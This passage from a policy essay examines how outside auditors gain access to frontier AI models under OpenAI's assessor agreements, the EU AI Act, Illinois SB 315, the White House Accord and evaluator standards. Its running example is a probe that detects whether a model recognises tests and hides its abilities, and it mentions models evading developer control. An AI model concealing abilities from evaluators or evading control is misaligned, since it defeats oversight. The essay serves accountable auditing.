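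OpenAI also restricts what assessors can report from conversations with staff. As Mowshowitz quotes the terms, Apollo may publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from a careless remark or a misunderstanding, but it will hinder audits most where written records are poorest. If an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a safety test, no log records the omission, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't publish the claim. It can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers at least know there is a gap.

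The case for approving individual assessors is stronger. UK Biobank's data leaked partly through people nobody had vetted, and governments must consent to each international inspector who visits their nuclear sites. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI screen staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But a company could use these grounds to keep out its most effective critics. Requiring the company to give written reasons for each refusal, and letting the assessor publish the number of refusals, would discourage this without weakening security.

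Refusing payment protects independence only in part. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. Transluce has declined payment, but it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the larger assessment it hopes to begin in 2027. An unpaid assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. A developer could reduce this pressure by committing at the start to several years of access, so that assessors know they will keep it even if they publish a critical report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

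## What do laws and standards require developers to open?

OpenAI chose its four assessors and decided how much they could see, and no law required it to give any of them access. Laws and standards are starting to limit that discretion, but many require only an audit of the company. An auditor can often check whether a developer followed its own safety policy by reading documents and interviewing staff. A duty to expose a model's internals would go further by entitling someone to run the test-awareness probe even if the developer objected.

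The table compares five instruments as they stood in early December 2026. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms, not AI models, but it shows how a regulator can give outsiders access to a company's confidential information.

| Instrument | Who may look | How deeply | Security rules | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The EU's AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | Whatever the evaluation needs, up to weights and employee-level access | Experts must keep secrets and maintain security protocols | Fines |
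| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators the developer engages | "Appropriate" access | Mostly left to the developer | The developer must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires each year | Materials "reasonably necessary" to check compliance | The developer may forbid copying and require on-site review | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
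| White House Accord | An auditor the developer hires | Not specified | Not specified | No legal penalty |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers a national regulator has vetted | Data held by very large platforms and search engines | The regulator sets the conditions | Fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover |

### The European Commission's power to demand access

The AI Act, passed in 2024, is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its *Article 92* allows the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, to evaluate a model itself if the information it requested from the developer is not enough to judge compliance. The office can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* identifies access to the model as the most significant part of this power.

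The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026), in force since 10 August, specifies that the Commission can demand access to source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, as well as "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Probes inspect that state and steering modifies it, so the Commission could order the entire test-awareness check. It can also demand "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", which is more than Transluce received from OpenAI.

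The regulation does not settle whether an evaluator who gets access to the weights may take a copy. Each decision must specify the technical means and conditions of access, so the Commission could ask for an interface on the developer's machines, as long as the interface's restrictions don't "materially impede" the evaluation. This would be safer, because a copy would be only as safe as the expert's computers. The Commission has to assess whether its experts have security protocols or can use someone else's, but the regulation sets no minimum comparable to RAND's security levels.

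The Commission can also require a developer to turn off any logging that would record the evaluation. This would stop the developer from collecting the auditor's prompts and training its next model on them. However, the developer would also use those logs to notice that someone had hijacked the evaluator's account, so turning them all off would be risky. An independent party could keep the logs instead. The developer would still learn something about the test, because Article 92 requires every request for access to state its purpose and reasons.

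A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the law, the Commission can also keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

These powers are strong, but only the Commission can use them. An outside auditor who suspects that a model hides its abilities has no right to demand its activations and would have to persuade the AI Office or its scientific panel to act.

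### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks agree to use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. If they found none, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

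The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify how deep it must go. A developer could argue that prompts and log-probabilities are appropriate for testing whether a model can help make a weapon, and might well be right. The argument is much weaker for detecting test awareness, because a model can recognise a test without any mention of it in its output.

A developer therefore has a lot of freedom to choose a shallow evaluation. But if the AI Office can't judge compliance from the results, Article 92 allows it to request more information and then demand access for itself.

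### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits begin a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which include a model evading its developer's control. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements for that framework.

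For this purpose the auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the company has to publish. The Act does not mention activations or make clear whether a running model counts as "materials". The depth of the audit will probably depend on what the company has promised, which gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. An auditor has a good case for examining or repeating a company's work if its framework commits it to measuring test awareness with probes, but would struggle to justify a probe if the framework mentions only questions and answers.

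The security provisions favour the developer, which can restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read material on its premises, much as a statistical agency does in a safe room. These rules suit someone reading a policy, but an auditor who trains probes also needs to save prompts and code between sessions, at least on the developer's server.

The Act's definition of deployment helps deeper audits. It excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation, so a developer can show auditors an unreleased model without first having to publish a transparency report on it.

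The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and explain its redactions as far as it safely can. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, so the officials who enforce the law might see no more than the public does.

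Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a first fine of $1 million would be 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. The Act has no separate penalty for withholding material from an auditor, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without that material did not meet the legal standard.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

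The heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board.

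The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms similarly. The signatories did accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The companies agreed on dates at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force. They will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committee meet by then.

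The deadline for hiring the auditor therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor would use to check the controls. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published commitments also don't specify what the auditors may see, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract that gives them documents but no model access. OpenAI might also point to its existing assessors, since it linked their agreements to the Accord.

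Illinois allows a developer to comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own rules, if the federal audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent. The Accord probably would not qualify in its present form, because it doesn't legally require an audit.

A separate federal framework for reviewing the most capable models is harder to assess because the administration kept it confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to models.

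### How researchers get data from online platforms

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audit with the independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. The EU law also treats auditing and access as separate duties. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an annual audit. Under Article 40, they must also give data to researchers they did not choose.

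Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video platform steers teenagers towards material about self-harm. They apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, for access to the platform's data. They must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data, and need it to study a systemic risk. They must also disclose their funding and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request.

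The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can ask only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Its request must propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide. Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 let the regulator specify how the researcher gets access, including through a secure processing environment similar to a research data centre.

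The EU has enforced a related right in the same article, which covers researchers' access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

A similar law for AI models would let an auditor apply to the AI Office to run the test-awareness probe. The developer could object that exporting activations would expose the model, but it would have to offer an alternative, such as training the probe on its own server and releasing only the accuracy. This would be much better than an unexplained refusal, and the auditor's future access would not depend on the developer's goodwill.

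Some parts of the procedure would need to change. An objection and a decision can take 30 days, longer than a 20-business-day (four-week) audit. Platform researchers mostly ask for records that already exist, whereas a model auditor designs new experiments after seeing the first results. The regulator would therefore have to approve a type of access in advance, such as probes at any layer with a fixed release limit, rather than each run.

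### Standards for access, security and confidence

Laws leave many practical details unspecified, and evaluators have begun to write standards for them. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce describes as a network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest, published AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). It sets minimum requirements for evaluators' independence, access and transparency.

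Shared minimum requirements help because evaluators negotiate with developers separately. If one evaluator insists on publishing its methods, a developer can turn to another that doesn't. That is harder if all evaluators make the same demands. But AEF-1 has no legal force, so an evaluator who finds a developer's terms unacceptable can only decline the work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites AEF-1 alongside guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, agencies that can keep a product or a reactor out of use.

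The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has studied the security risks of third-party access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts to identify seven risks: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists. A matrix rates the severity of each risk for six types of access, from ordinary queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure.

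The framework then matches each risk with technical, procedural or contractual protections and assigns each protection to the developer, the evaluator or both. For the test-awareness probe, keeping activations on the server addresses much of the risk of reconstruction, but it does not protect against a stolen login or an account that still works after the audit. Those risks require short-lived permissions and identity checks, which might also have made the shared logins at UK Biobank harder to use.

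Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access outsiders get. People from METR, Transluce and AVERI also took part, which makes the framework less likely to reflect only the developers' worries. The framework does not cover access by government regulators, so the Commission would need to check whether a regulator faces different threats before adopting it for Article 92.

Neither standard specifies how much confidence to place in a finished audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this. The levels depend on how much the auditor has to take on trust as well as on the depth of access. An auditor could read every activation and still provide weak assurance if the developer had chosen the model, the prompts and the time of the visit.

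| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on the company's information and mainly assesses particular systems | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, and a broader look at the organisation | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
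| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An Illinois audit could come close to AAL-2 in how much the auditor sees of the organisation, because the auditor has to assess internal controls as well as documents. But the Act does not require the auditor to test a model independently. The Accord's published terms contain too little detail to assign it a level.

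These standards come from a small community. Stosz, Foster and George Balston of AVERI helped write both AEF-1 and the assurance levels, and RUSI thanks all three for contributing to its project. Agreement among the documents is therefore weaker evidence of wide consensus than it may seem.

### Should developers be free to refuse?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when they are. The Forum believes they can confirm a developer's results, test them with independent methods and add expertise that the company lacks. The case for voluntary access is that it can move quickly and adapt to each model. METR was working inside Anthropic long before the first compulsory audit in Illinois, and saw material that the Illinois law may never require a company to show.

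A voluntary system is weak because a company can stay out of it or admit only evaluators it likes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who receives access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Some researchers have therefore called for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. That would protect people who test public models, but it wouldn't give anyone access to activations.

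Contracts can make voluntary access more dependable. Charnock and colleagues want these contracts to cover access rights, security, independence and legal protection, with measures such as session limits, activity logs and rules for ending access. They acknowledge that it is hard for either side to predict every kind of access an evaluator will need, and the developer usually has more bargaining power when the evaluator asks to change the contract.

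Making access compulsory stops developers from refusing it but creates other problems. A regulator that holds weights becomes another target for thieves, and it may lack the staff to use its access well. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly so that society does not depend entirely on governments' expertise and speed. They also suggest including audit requirements in public procurement, especially for health and defence. A developer could still refuse an audit, but it would lose the contract.

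The most workable arrangement is probably a legal right to access that regulators use when contracts fail to provide it. Most audits could continue under negotiated terms, and developers would have less reason to insist on unreasonable terms if the AI Office could order access instead. In the EU, the Commission can already compel access for itself, but independent auditors have no procedure for requesting it.

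### Who should approve the auditors?

Illinois lets developers choose their own auditors. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but needs no licence. A developer that dislikes one auditor's report can hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

The European Commission chooses its own experts, normally through an open call, and can keep a standing list. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, but these don't automatically exclude an expert. This rule may be awkward to apply, because the people with the most experience of testing closed models have often gained it through agreements with the companies that make them. A developer can object to an expert but has no veto. Transluce's agreement, by contrast, lets OpenAI approve each member of the team.

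Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme run by the evaluation field, with different tiers and specialist endorsements. They would have a non-profit "auditor of auditors" oversee it, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants of listed companies in the United States. This non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) earlier proposed an EU taskforce, within the AI Act's bodies, to uphold quality standards for the evaluations themselves.

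Accreditation could also exclude some evaluators. The field is already concentrated in well-resourced places, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites work showing that evaluators from the Global South are consistently underrepresented. Expensive certificates would probably make this worse. Basing the requirements on the level of access would reduce the problem, because people who only send prompts to a public model don't need the security vetting required of those who can steer an unreleased one.

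Evaluators should help write the technical standards, since few other people can recognize a good probe. But they shouldn't make the final decision on who qualifies, because the field is so small that they would often be judging colleagues or competitors. Developers have an even clearer conflict of interest. A public body is better placed to grant and withdraw accreditation, if it can hire people who can tell a careful audit from a superficial one.
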